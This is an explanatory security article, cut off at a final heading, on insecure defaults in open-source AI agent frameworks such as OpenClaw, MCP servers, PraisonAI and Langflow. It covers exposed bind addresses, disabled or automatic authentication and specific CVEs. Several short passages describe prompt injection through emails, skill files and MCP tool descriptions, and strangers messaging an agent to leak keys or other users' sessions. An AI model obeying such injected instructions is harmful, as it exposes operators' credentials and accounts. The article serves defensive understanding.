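# Insecure defaults in open-source AI agent frameworks: network exposure, missing authentication and unreviewed plugins

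## How an agent framework runs and who can reach it

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, accounts and memory so that the model's output can lead to actions on a computer. The operator, who is the person or organisation that installs the framework, can use it to sort an inbox, edit files, run commands or answer messages in a team chat. Many frameworks are open source, which means anyone may download and change the code. Operators usually run these frameworks themselves, on a laptop or a rented server, so much of their security depends on the defaults, the values that settings have when the operator does not choose any. An insecure default leaves the system open to strangers unless the operator changes it. Developers of several agent frameworks have shipped programs that accept connections from any network or do not require a password, and some frameworks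 draw extensions from public registries that publish them without prior review.

The best-documented case is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 as a relay for WhatsApp messages. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name, the project became Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later. Write-ups from that month may use any of the three names. When announcing the last change, the project reported 2 million visitors in one week and over 100,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub and indicate interest rather than the number of installations. The software developer Simon Willison put the count at over 114,000 when the project was two months old, and by March 2 it had reached 247,000. In February, Steinberger announced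 that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

### The path of one message

OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a long-running process that accepts connections and passes requests to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway per machine holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and the other chat services. The operator's control programs (a desktop app, a command-line tool and a web page) connect to the same process. Phones and other computers can also connect to it as "nodes", which give the agent access to their camera, screen recording or location.

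Suppose the operator sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to find the plumber's invoice and send it to their accountant. The gateway receives the message and matches it to a session, the conversation it belongs to. The framework then assembles the model's input. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a base prompt, text from installed skills and a set of context files, and the session history is also included. The framework sends all of this to the model provider in an ordinary internet request, usually on the operator's paid account.

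freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model's response is either a text reply or a tool call, a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. The framework intercepts the call and runs the tool, because the model cannot open a mailbox itself. For the invoice, the first call might search the mail folder. The result goes back into the context, a second call sends the message, and the loop continues until the model replies without another call. Before each call, OpenClaw checks that the arguments have the right form for the tool, but a request to delete the whole folder can pass this check.

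A tool can access whatever the operator allows. A command may run on the gateway's own machine, on a paired node, or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent's tools can use. OpenClaw describes the agent's usual working folder as "not a hard sandbox", and the agent can work outside it. On an installation for one trusted operator, commands on the host run without an approval prompt by default. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The transcript stays on disk after the run, and any process or user with access to the file system can read it. OpenClaw warns that it can include pasted secrets, file contents and command output.

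Other frameworks arrange the parts differently but work in much the same way, with the model requesting actions and the surrounding software carrying them out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it. On that view, the gateway should control who can message the agent, rather than relying on a prompt that tells the model to ignore strangers.

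Two kinds of add-on extend this loop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by a separate program, the MCP server. One server might search a company's documents while another controls a design program. Some MCP servers listen for network connections and hold the credentials for the service behind them, so a stranger who reaches one does not need the agent to use that service. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md, and the framework puts skill text into the prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that these agents are designed to follow such instructions, whether the text comes from an MCP tool description or from an add-on on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. It is hard to establish where a given instruction came from.

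### Ports, addresses and what stands in front of them

A port is a number that distinguishes one program's network connections from another's on the same computer. OpenClaw's gateway uses port 18789. A network interface, such as a Wi-Fi card, an Ethernet socket or a VPN's virtual adapter, connects the machine to a network and has its own address. A program binds to the addresses on which it accepts connections. If it binds to loopback (127.0.0.1 or ::1), it accepts connections only from the same machine, while binding to 0.0.0.0, or all interfaces, lets it accept them on every IPv4 network the machine is attached to.

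When an agent framework listens for connections from other machines, who can reach it depends on where it runs. On a laptop behind a home router, it is usually reachable only by other devices on the same Wi-Fi. Anyone on the internet can reach it on a rented server with a public address, unless a firewall blocks the traffic. OpenClaw's gateway binds to loopback on an ordinary installation, so it accepts connections only from the same machine, but OpenClaw's *Security* notes that its container images do not bind to loopback.

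A container is a package that holds a program with its own file system and, usually, its own private network, so it runs the same way on any host. A reverse proxy is a server that accepts outside connections and passes them to a program behind it, so every connection appears to that program to come from the proxy. Both make it harder to tell from a setting alone who can reach the program. A token is a long secret string that a client presents in place of a password. Checking the token is authentication, which establishes who is connecting, while authorization determines what that caller may do. Authorization in OpenClaw is fairly coarse, because an authenticated operator is trusted across the whole gateway. For remote access, OpenClaw recommends a VPN or an encrypted SSH tunnel, which carries the connection to the gateway's loopback address and leaves the port closed to everyone else.

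Besides connecting through the port, anyone can reach the agent without a change to the network settings if the gateway accepts their message from a chat service. OpenClaw therefore answers unknown senders on most channels with a pairing code instead of processing their messages.

### What a stranger gains

A stranger who can reach an agent can, in principle, use whatever access the operator gave it, whereas a visitor to an ordinary web page can only see what the owner published and do what its forms allow. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them, and most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

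An agent that reads mail and posts to Slack needs keys for both and for the model provider, all stored in one installation. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a security researcher who in January 2026 found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet. The researcher read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, then used the chat window to invoke the agent's skills and obtained root, or full administrative rights, inside the container. Root inside the container does not give control of the host machine, but the keys in the configuration file work from anywhere, so the container does little to protect the connected accounts.

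By default, an OpenClaw agent running outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. A stranger who can give instructions to one such agent can therefore ask it for what is in the other agents' sessions.

Agents take orders in plain language. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) uses dummy secrets to reconstruct how an agent could expose keys, based on a user's report. Someone asks the agent to debug a local project, and the agent searches the likely configuration files, reads one that holds keys, and includes them in its answer. The request in that example was innocent, but a stranger could make the same one without knowing where the file is. A model may refuse a suspicious order, but OpenClaw advises operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model and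 to limit the damage by other means.

An unprotected agent is more like an administrator's console without a password than a web page. Such consoles gave anyone who reached them control of the machine long before language models existed. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) class exposed services and weak authentication as conventional weaknesses, made more consequential by an agent that can immediately act on whatever access it has. An intruder who reaches the agent may also find the owner's mail and chat accounts already signed in, and can use the agent to search them.

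### Insecure default, vulnerability and misconfiguration

Vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and insecure defaults can all cause an exposure, and the terms are often confused. A vulnerability is a flaw in the code that makes the program do something its developers did not intend. A misconfiguration is an unsafe choice by the operator. For example, OpenClaw has an authentication mode called "none", meant for private networks, and an operator who selects it on a public server has misconfigured the gateway. An insecure default is an unsafe setting that comes with the product and takes effect without the operator choosing it, even though the code works as intended.

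The distinction matters mostly because the fixes differ. Developers patch vulnerabilities, but only the operator can correct a misconfiguration. Developers can also change an insecure default, though the new default may not affect installations that already have the old value saved in their settings. Li and colleagues also use "insecure by default" more broadly, to describe the whole design of agents that combine untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access. Changing a single setting would not make that design secure.

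Security researchers classify such faults using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types that MITRE maintains. A CVE number instead identifies one specific flaw in one product.

MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers insecure defaults that developers expect an installer or administrator to change. According to the entry, developers usually choose such defaults to keep a product as open and easy to use as possible, assuming the administrator can or should tighten them later, but some administrators never do.

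MITRE's *CWE-1327* covers binding to 0.0.0.0. Its example is a signing server, and the fix is to bind to 127.0.0.1 instead. The only consequence it lists is denial of service, in which strangers flood the server with requests. For an agent, that is among the milder outcomes. MITRE's *CWE-306*, missing authentication for a critical function, covers more serious ones, in which an attacker gains the privileges of the exposed function and may be able to run arbitrary code. One of its recorded examples is a workflow management product that attackers exploited because its default setting allowed every API request without authentication.

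So the entries describe different aspects of an exposure (how the setting came about, who can connect, and what the program requires of them), and one product can fit all three, as the open-source AI framework LlamaFarm does. GCVE's *Binding to an Unrestricted IP Address*, a public list of vulnerability records, includes an October 2026 report that LlamaFarm's server, through version 0.0.34, bound to all interfaces by default and required no authentication, so anyone on a neighbouring network could read stored API keys and delete projects. The record carries only the label CWE-1327. It also describes a bug in the command-line tool, which silently discarded any different address an operator set and so left the server exposed.

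An insecure default can also combine with a vulnerability, as it did in 9router, a program that relays requests to AI providers using the operator's paid keys. It bound to all interfaces by default while showing the operator "localhost", the name for loopback. Remote callers were supposed to present a key, but the program decided who was local by reading a line of the request that the caller writes. In a live test that GCVE reproduces, the program refused an unaltered request from another address but accepted the same request with "localhost" in that line. Either fault alone would have done far less harm, because a loopback binding would have kept the remote caller out and a sound check would have required the key.

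In Keycloak, a widely used login server, an insecure default made an operator's choice riskier. Turning on debug mode opened the debugging port on all network interfaces, so an attacker on the same network could attach to it and run code. Debugging a live server is arguably a misconfiguration, but few operators who do it intend to give everyone on the network access to the debugging port.

A vulnerability can also look like a misconfiguration, as happened with fastify-cli, a tool for web developers. According to GCVE, versions before 8.0.1 ignored the address that the user had explicitly chosen for the debugging interface and bound the interface to a broadly reachable address instead. To someone scanning from outside, this would have looked like the developer's mistake.

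The harm an exposed port can cause depends on what the server behind it can do. Version 0.8.0 of argocd-mcp, an MCP server that lets agents manage software deployments in Argo CD, listened on every network interface. Once the operator had stored an access token in it, it accepted callers without credentials, so anyone who could reach it could use the operator's token to create and change deployments. The vulnerability has the maximum severity score of 10. LlamaFarm's scores 7.2, partly because its assessors assumed an attacker on a neighbouring network rather than anywhere on the internet.

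Akhond and colleagues assigned 521 weakness labels, of 59 types, to 342 Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw. A label means that the report contains evidence of the weakness, not that anyone confirmed an attack would work. One post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, credentials in plain text and poor logging. Projects also disagree on whether an unsafe default counts as a vulnerability. The database project Apache IoTDB published an "Insecure Default Configuration Vulnerability" in March 2026, with a critical rating, and told users to upgrade. OpenClaw closes reports about its gateway-wide access to sessions without action, because it expects everyone who shares a gateway to trust one another.

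## Network binding: which machines can connect

A program binds by asking the operating system for a socket, an endpoint for network traffic, and attaching it to an address and a port. When a connection request arrives, the operating system compares its destination address and port with the sockets on which programs are listening. It passes the connection to the program with the matching socket, or rejects the request if there is no match. This happens before the program can ask for a password, so the binding determines which machines can reach the login.

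### One address or all of them

A laptop running OpenClaw's gateway on port 18789 might have the address 192.168.1.20 on the home Wi-Fi and 100.101.5.7 on a VPN.

If the gateway binds to loopback, a browser on the laptop can reach it at 127.0.0.1:18789, and the packets never leave the machine. A phone on the same Wi-Fi cannot use that address, because on the phone 127.0.0.1 means the phone. If the phone tries the laptop's Wi-Fi address, 192.168.1.20:18789, the packet reaches the laptop, but the laptop refuses the connection because no socket is listening on that address. Any program on the laptop can still connect, under any user account, and a web page open in the laptop's browser sometimes can too.

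If the gateway binds only to 100.101.5.7, other devices on the VPN can connect, but a phone that tries the Wi-Fi address cannot. Local tools that connect to the gateway at 127.0.0.1 would also fail. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, the gateway therefore opens an extra loopback socket when the operator picks a single address of this kind, and startup fails if it cannot open both. Its "tailnet" mode selects the address that the VPN product Tailscale assigns and falls back to loopback when there is none.

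The all-interfaces address, 0.0.0.0, is a wildcard that also covers any IPv4 address the machine acquires later. When a laptop running the gateway joins a café's Wi-Fi and receives a new address, the gateway accepts connections at that address without a restart, so an operator who checked the exposure at home still doesn't know what it is at the café. IPv6 has its own wildcard, "::", which on many systems also covers IPv4. OpenClaw calls this mode "lan", for local area network, although the setting does not limit connections to the local network.

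### What routers and firewalls add

A home router shares one public IPv4 address among all the devices in the house. It records which device opened each outgoing connection and sends the replies there. A new connection from outside matches no record, so the router drops it. This protects an agent carelessly set to listen on all network interfaces quite well, although the protection is mostly a side effect of sharing the address. It fails if the operator forwards the agent's port, or if a program on the network sets up the forwarding automatically. It also doesn't block connections from devices inside the house, such as a guest's phone or an infected television. With IPv6, each device usually has its own public address, so protection depends on the router's firewall.

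A host firewall runs on the same machine as the gateway and can reject packets by port or source address before they reach the socket. Ubuntu, a common choice for rented servers, ships with UFW, a firewall tool that is off by default. A cloud firewall filters traffic in the hosting provider's network before it reaches the server. Some providers block all incoming traffic until the customer opens a port, and others allow all of it until the customer adds a rule. The same installation guide can therefore produce a private gateway on one provider and a public one on another.

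For operators who need access from the local network, OpenClaw's *Network exposure* recommends a firewall rule that admits a short list of source addresses, rather than forwarding the port broadly. It also covers a smaller leak through mDNS, the protocol printers use to announce themselves to nearby computers. The gateway can announce itself the same way, and on macOS it does so automatically. The standard announcement includes the gateway's port number, so someone on the same Wi-Fi would not have to scan for it. An optional fuller version adds a file path that reveals the user's name.

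### The same gateway in four places

The table shows who can open a connection to one gateway under each bind setting, whether or not the gateway requires a password. The entries are for a network where nobody has forwarded a port on the router or added firewall rules.

| Where the gateway runs | Loopback bind | All-interfaces bind |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop at home | Programs on the laptop | Every device on the home network |
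| Laptop on café Wi-Fi | Programs on the laptop | Other customers, unless the café's network keeps its clients apart |
| Rented server, no firewall | Programs on the server | Anyone on the internet |
| Container on a rented server, no firewall | Programs inside the container, and not even the server that hosts it | The host and other containers on the same network, plus anyone on the internet if the operator publishes the port on all the host's addresses |

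On a laptop or an ordinary server, a gateway bound to loopback accepts connections only from the machine itself, whatever network the machine is on. This is the main argument for making loopback the default, since an operator can move the installation without reconsidering the network. Remote access is still possible through an SSH tunnel, because the SSH service connects to the gateway from within the server.

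The container does not fit this pattern. There, loopback is so strict that it usually makes the gateway useless.

### Containers and published ports

A container has its own loopback interface. Docker, the most common container software, connects the container to the host through a virtual network called a bridge. The operator publishes a port to allow connections from outside. For example, the option "-p 18789:18789" makes Docker forward port 18789 on the host to port 18789 in the container. The forwarded traffic arrives on the container's virtual Ethernet interface, eth0, so it doesn't reach a gateway that listens only on the container's loopback.

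OpenClaw users ran into this problem. OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, a documentation change made in response to a problem report, gives two solutions. The operator can either give the container the host's own network, so that 127.0.0.1 refers to the host again, or have the gateway listen on all interfaces inside the container.

Most people choose the wildcard, which exposes fairly little inside a container. It admits the host, other containers on the same network and any machine with a route to the container's private address. Whether strangers can connect depends on the host address on which Docker publishes the port. With "18789:18789", Docker uses every address the host has. With "127.0.0.1:18789:18789", only programs on the host can connect through the published port. A containerised gateway therefore has two binds, one inside the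 container and one on the host, and restricting the host bind makes up for using the wildcard inside the container.

Twingate's *How to Set Up and Secure OpenClaw with Docker Compose* describes a tidier arrangement, which keeps the gateway on loopback and runs a reverse proxy in the same network namespace. The two programs share one set of interfaces, so the proxy can reach the gateway at localhost. Docker has moved towards narrow publishing in one of its own products. According to its *Release notes*, version 0.53.0 of Docker Sandboxes, from November 11, 2026, began automatically publishing ports on loopback for "kits", its installable packages.

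An operator who publishes the port on every address may still rely on the host firewall, but on Linux this can fail without warning. The kernel sends packets addressed to the machine itself through a chain of rules called INPUT, and packets addressed elsewhere through forwarding chains. For packets sent to a published port, Docker changes the destination to the container's private address before the kernel chooses between these paths, so they go through the forwarding chains. A UFW rule that blocks port 18789 is in the INPUT path and therefore doesn't apply to them, but the firewall's status page still lists the port as blocked.

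OpenClaw's documented remedy is to put the firewall rules in a chain called DOCKER-USER, which the kernel checks before Docker's own rules accept the traffic. Its example allows replies to existing connections, traffic from private address ranges, and web traffic on ports 80 and 443, and drops all other new connections. OpenClaw warns that IPv6 has separate tables and needs a matching policy, and that rules naming a network card such as eth0 can silently do nothing on a server where the card is called ens3. The final step, a port scan of the server's public address, is the only one that tests the result directly. A cloud firewall avoids the problem because it filters packets before they reach the host.

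### The dispute over OpenClaw's default

On February 9, 2026, the security-rating company SecurityScorecard published an internet scan that found tens of thousands of exposed OpenClaw control panels. It attributed many of the exposures to the software's defaults. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that OpenClaw binds its control interface to all network interfaces "out of the box". According to a summary republished by HEAL Security, the default is 0.0.0.0:18789 but should have been 127.0.0.1.

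On January 30 the security vendor Hunto AI (2026) had already described the default differently, writing that the service binds to localhost and that users frequently change this to get remote access. By that account, most of the exposed panels would be misconfigured.

The source code supports Hunto AI's account for installations made directly on a computer. OpenClaw's startup code checks for a bind setting on the command line, then in environment variables, then in the configuration file, and uses "loopback" if it finds none. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an outside review of the code, found the same fallback in version 2026.2.6-3, the current release when SecurityScorecard published its report. The analysis rated the "out of the box" claim misleading and attributed the exposed bind to the project's Compose file, which starts the gateway in a Docker container.

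That analysis deserves some caution because it comes from *Explain OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot/Clawdbot)*, a guide that its author, the GitHub user centminmod, describes as a reconciliation of AI-generated summaries with key claims checked against the repository. On this point, though, the guide quotes the relevant line, and the project's code and documentation agree with it.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenClaw Security* (2026), a guide from May, gives a third account, in which earlier releases defaulted to 0.0.0.0 and the project switched to loopback around version 2026.4. That date is wrong, because the February code already had the loopback fallback. An earlier open default also looks unlikely, because OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026), documentation from January 12, when the program was still called Clawdbot, describes a block on binding beyond loopback without authentication. None of this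 evidence covers the releases of November and December 2025. That gap matters somewhat, since 78% of the panels in SecurityScorecard's scan carried one of the project's two earlier names, and those versions may have been more permissive, according to the outside analysis.

SecurityScorecard was right about the bind for container installs. OpenClaw's early guide *Docker (optional)* gives "lan" as the default for container use. The Compose file in OpenClaw 2026.3.2 starts the gateway with that setting and publishes port 18789 on all of the host's addresses, because it doesn't specify one. Anyone who installed OpenClaw this way on a rented server without a cloud firewall put the gateway on the public internet, though the setup script generated a token for it.

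The project's defenders reply that container networking requires binding to 0.0.0.0. This explains the bind inside the container but not the one on the host. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* says the "lan" default exists so that http://127.0.0.1:18789 works on the host. Publishing the port on the host's loopback address would have achieved that while blocking connections from other machines.

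Operators can also start OpenClaw's container image without the Compose file, and the project's documents differ from month to month on which address the gateway then binds to by default. In version 2026.3.1, from March, the image started the gateway on loopback "for security", with a comment that this made it unreachable through a published port. By May the default depended on where the program was running. According to a release note from OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.5.10-beta.5 extended container detection to the hosting service Fly so that the gateway's bind default there would match other containers. In July, OpenClaw documented that the gateway normally binds to loopback, but binds to 0.0.0.0 in a detected container.

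The September version of OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* again described loopback as the default inside the container, in the same words as the spring note. The October and December documentation returned to the container exception. The most likely explanation is that the September text was out of date and the behaviour had not changed back, since the May release note and the July text both describe the exception.

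| How the operator installed it | Version or date | Where the gateway listens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on a computer | February to December 2026 | Loopback |
| With the project's Compose file | 2026.2.6-3 and 2026.3.2 | All interfaces in the container; in 2026.3.2 the file also publishes the port on every host address |
| From the image alone | 2026.3.1 | Loopback in the container, so a published port leads nowhere |
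| From the image alone | July 2026 onward, with the September text dissenting | All interfaces in the container; the image publishes no port itself |

Because of the change to the image, an old command copied from a tutorial now has a different effect. In March, running the image with "-p 18789:18789" started a gateway that nobody outside the container could reach. In December, with Tailscale off and a token configured, the same option opens the gateway on every address of the host. OpenClaw correctly states that the image publishes no port of its own and that reachability depends on the surrounding network.

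SecurityScorecard described one common installation route as though it were the whole product. Its scan could not show whether the Compose file or the operator had opened a panel to the internet, because an exposed panel looks the same from the internet in both cases. It is therefore unknown how many panels were exposed each way and how much of the blame belongs to the default.

Even when the gateway listens only on loopback, the components around it may not. GitLab's *GHSA-qw99-grcx-4pvm* (2026) records a flaw in the relay that connects OpenClaw to a Chrome extension. The relay's check classed the wildcard address 0.0.0.0 as loopback, so a relay configured with that address could accept connections on all interfaces. The advisory links the fix to version 2026.2.12.

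### MCP servers with the wildcard written in

The same fault was widespread in MCP servers before OpenClaw existed. In June 2025, Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025) reported in *Threat Research* that the security company Backslash had analysed the code of thousands of publicly available MCP servers, about half of those then in existence. All were meant to run on the user's own machine. The most common weakness, with hundreds of cases, was an explicit bind to 0.0.0.0. Backslash named it NeighborJack because a person at the next café table could use a developer's MCP server without touching the laptop.

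Backslash read code and did not scan networks, so its figure is a count of published programs and doesn't show how many running servers strangers could reach. A rarely installed server counts as much as a popular one. The finding is also well over a year old and describes MCP's early months. It does show how the mistake arises. When a developer writes the wildcard address into a program, it becomes the setting for every user who doesn't check.

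Dozens of the servers allowed callers to run arbitrary commands on the host because of careless input handling or other bugs. Naamnih and Ginzburg found "several" that also used the wildcard bind, which would let anyone on the same network take over the machine without logging in. They advise developers to avoid the network where possible. An MCP server can instead communicate over stdio, the standard input and output streams of a process that the agent's software starts itself, which requires no open port. Where a local server does need a port, they recommend binding it to 127.0.0.1.

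Akamai, a web infrastructure company, later reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an AI-supported tool and found a more serious instance in StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, a database for fast analysis of live data. Before version 2.0.0, when an operator switched the server to HTTP, it bound to 0.0.0.0 on port 8080 and required no credentials. Its only check on a database query was that it began with "SELECT". Anyone who could reach the port could query any table, and Akamai considered a full remote takeover of the database possible. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, received the maximum severity score of 10.

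Akamai contacted StarTree on September 30, 2025, and two weeks later StarTree added a login option to its MCP server. The weak query check stayed in the code, so enabling the login only limits who can exploit it. Alibaba's MCP server for managed databases listened on 0.0.0.0 at port 8006 and let any caller search descriptions of the database's tables. Alibaba classed the report of this problem as "not applicable" and did not change the code.

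### Is the wildcard bind a flaw in itself?

MITRE's catalogue lists binding to an unrestricted address as a weakness in its own right. Akamai's researchers, describing Pinot's server, one of the worst cases on record, call the same bind "not inherently problematic". Public web servers bind this way, a program in a container usually has to, and an MCP server shared by a team must accept connections from more than one machine. On this view, the fault in Pinot's server was the missing login, and the bind would have been harmless with a sound login.

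Requiring a password does not make an exposed port harmless, because the login may have flaws and some requests may bypass it. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* lists a flaw, which OpenClaw patched in version 2026.1.20, that let a local caller without credentials run code through the gateway's connection. When a flaw can be exploited without a password, the damage is limited by the number of people who can reach the port, and the bind address largely determines that number.

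A password can also leak on its way to the gateway. OpenClaw warns that unencrypted connections expose the shared secret to anyone along the route. The lack of encryption matters little for traffic to 127.0.0.1, which stays inside the machine, but on a café network another user could read the secret and gain full operator access.

In the security policy for release 2026.2.15, OpenClaw's developers tell operators not to bind the gateway directly to 0.0.0.0 on the public internet, because the software "is not hardened for public exposure". They ask for strong authentication even behind an SSH tunnel or Tailscale. Current versions will not start with the gateway bound beyond loopback unless a login is configured, which prevents the worst combination of a wide bind and no authentication. However, publishing a single port can still expose the gateway to the internet, which the developers advise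 against.

For a personal agent installed directly on a computer, binding to the wildcard address by default is a design mistake even with a password, because the usual client runs on the same machine and doesn't need it. An agent in a container must bind to the wildcard address inside the container, so the default that matters is the host address on which its port is published.

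## Authentication that is switched off, skipped or shared

A program that accepts a connection still has to check who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). An agent's interface might let callers send messages, start workflows, read old conversations, call tools directly or change the configuration, but few callers need all of these. A colleague who asks the agent for meeting summaries, for example, does not need its stored keys. The services behind the agent cannot make up for a missing check, because they receive only the operator's credentials, whoever sent the request.

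Most of these interfaces are web APIs. A caller sends a request to an endpoint, a server address that handles one kind of request, and includes a token in the Authorization header. This is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The server should return an error if the token is missing or wrong. That protection is lost if the developers ship the software with the check turned off, if the software logs every visitor in automatically, or if many installations share a well-known token. The MCP standard makes authorization optional.

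### PraisonAI's check that always passed

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together, includes an old web server (api_server.py) that lets other programs start a workflow. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in this server, now numbered CVE-2026-44338. Both of the server's protected endpoints used a function for checking callers, but the code fixed AUTH_ENABLED at "False", which made the function approve every request. An operator would have had to edit the program to require a password.

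The server answered two kinds of request from anyone who could reach it. GET /agents listed the agents and named the file that defines them. POST /chat ran the workflow in that file, agents.yaml, and returned the result. The caller had to include a "message" field, but the server ignored its contents, so any message started the same workflow.

The harm therefore depends on what the operator had configured. If the workflow summarises the morning's news, a stranger gets a news summary and the operator pays the model provider for it, which becomes expensive over thousands of requests. If the workflow reads a customer database and posts the result to Slack, each request repeats both steps and may also give the stranger a copy of the result. According to Clark's (2026) *CVE-2026-44338*, an analysis for the cloud security company Sysdig, PraisonAI workflows commonly have access to a shell, files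 and the web, but the stranger can only run what the operator had already written. The severity score of 7.3 reflects this limit, with the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability all rated low.

The flaw affected versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33. When an operator launched the script directly, it also listened on all interfaces on port 8080.

GitHub published its advisory on May 11, 2026, at 13:56 UTC. Sysdig runs early-warning systems on several cloud providers to measure how soon attackers react to advisories. At 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later, a scanner that identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0" requested /agents without a token. It made two passes of about 70 requests each. The first looked for common leaks such as stray configuration files, and the second focused on AI agent software.

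The scanner was only probing; it never sent POST /chat, so it started no workflow, and Clark reports no stolen data or break-in at any operator's installation. Clark reads the requests as a validation step, in which someone lists vulnerable machines for other tools to attack later. That is plausible, but Sysdig did not report a later attack. The Hacker News (2026) called the activity attempted exploitation, which slightly overstates what was only a request for a list of agents.

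The probe came after three days if the interval is counted from the public CVE record, which GCVE (2026) dates to May 8. The fact that the server shipped with authentication disabled was already public in the record's title, and an attacker needed only an ordinary web request to exploit it.

Users may not have been able to upgrade straight away. OSV lists 4.6.34 as the fixed version, but another OSV entry, *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026), lists 4.6.33 as still the newest release on the Python package registry on May 16.

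That entry concerns PraisonAI's deploy command, which generates a new server. The generated server contained the same check, again off by default, and the command gave no warning. The code's default address was loopback, but the recommended sample file changed it to 0.0.0.0, so an operator who followed the sample got an open server. The entry gives the flaw a score of 9.8, partly on the assumption that the caller's own text reaches the agents. The evidence for that assumption is weaker, because the quoted code shows the login check but not the chat endpoint.

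Other parts of PraisonAI had the same problem. GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026) describes a Jobs API that let callers run agents without authentication, which the researcher confirmed on version 4.6.48, well after the May fix. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Praisonai package* includes a report on AgentOS, another PraisonAI server, which passes the caller's message straight to the agent. A stranger could therefore give the agent new instructions, which the legacy server did not allow. An earlier advisory had listed AgentOS as patched, but it still accepted requests with no token or a wrong one. Another GitLab advisory covers AgentTeam.launch(), a Python function that starts an open server on all interfaces by default.

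| Part of PraisonAI | What an anonymous caller could do | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy server | List agents and run the configured workflow | 2.5.6 to 4.6.33 |
| Server written by the deploy command | Reach the same two endpoints | Up to 4.6.39 |
| AgentOS | Send the agent any message | Listed as patched in 4.5.128, still open in 4.6.57 |
| Jobs API | Run agents | Confirmed on 4.6.48 |
| AgentTeam.launch() | Run agents | Open in the latest release when the advisory appeared |

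Each server had its own login code and defaults, and the developers fixed them one server at a time. An operator who upgraded in response to the May advisory could reasonably have believed that the framework now required a token.

### Langflow's automatic administrator

Langflow, another open-source tool for building agents and workflows, has password-protected accounts and separates ordinary users from superusers, who have full administrative rights. But when its LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN setting is on, Langflow signs each visitor in as a superuser without asking for a password. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), the setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released on October 22, 2026. The setting's description in the code includes a warning that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in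 development environments."

IBM, which receives Langflow's vulnerability reports, had dealt with the problem in July. Its *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) states that anyone who could reach the login endpoint could get a superuser token valid for 365 days. The flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, and IBM told users to upgrade to 1.10.1.

IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), a bulletin from the same day, describes how a stranger with such a token could run commands on the server. Langflow lets users write their own components in Python and has an endpoint that checks the code for errors. The endpoint did this by executing the function definitions it received, and Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately, including the default values of arguments. A caller could put a system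 command in one of those values, and the server would run it during the check. In August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw, CVE-2026-9198, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

Automatic login also exposed a fault in Langflow's Python interpreter component. The component was supposed to restrict code to approved modules, by default only the mathematics module. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* explains that Python's built-in functions remained available, including those that open files and import other modules. On a server with a real login, an attacker would first have needed an account, but automatic login gave one to anyone who could connect.

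On October 28 IBM published four more flaws, affecting every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. It described one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-93680 and explains that the earlier fixes had shortened token lifetimes, but an anonymous request to the login endpoint still returned a full superuser session.

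A shorter token lifetime helps when someone steals a token from a log or a browser, because the stolen copy soon stops working. It does very little against a caller who can request a new token whenever the old one expires. The title of IBM's July bulletin correctly identified the fault as issuing tokens to strangers, but the fix mostly shortened how long those tokens lasted.

Langflow 1.13.0, also released on October 22, turned automatic login off by default. The change may have come late partly because it disrupts existing users, a disruption that would have been much smaller if the first release had required a password. Operators who relied on automatic login had to prepare their account for a password before upgrading, or risk being unable to sign in. Langflow's documentation also warns locked-out users that reinstalling the program can permanently remove their workflows.

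As of October 30, CISA's catalogue listed six other Langflow flaws but not CVE-2026-93680. Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing attacks, already had a module for it. The module connects to Langflow's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the available tools but does not run them. Its author tested it on a server with automatic login turned on. According to The Hacker News, IBM did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off were also vulnerable. Operators who had turned it off therefore still had good reason to upgrade.

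### LiteLLM's well-known key

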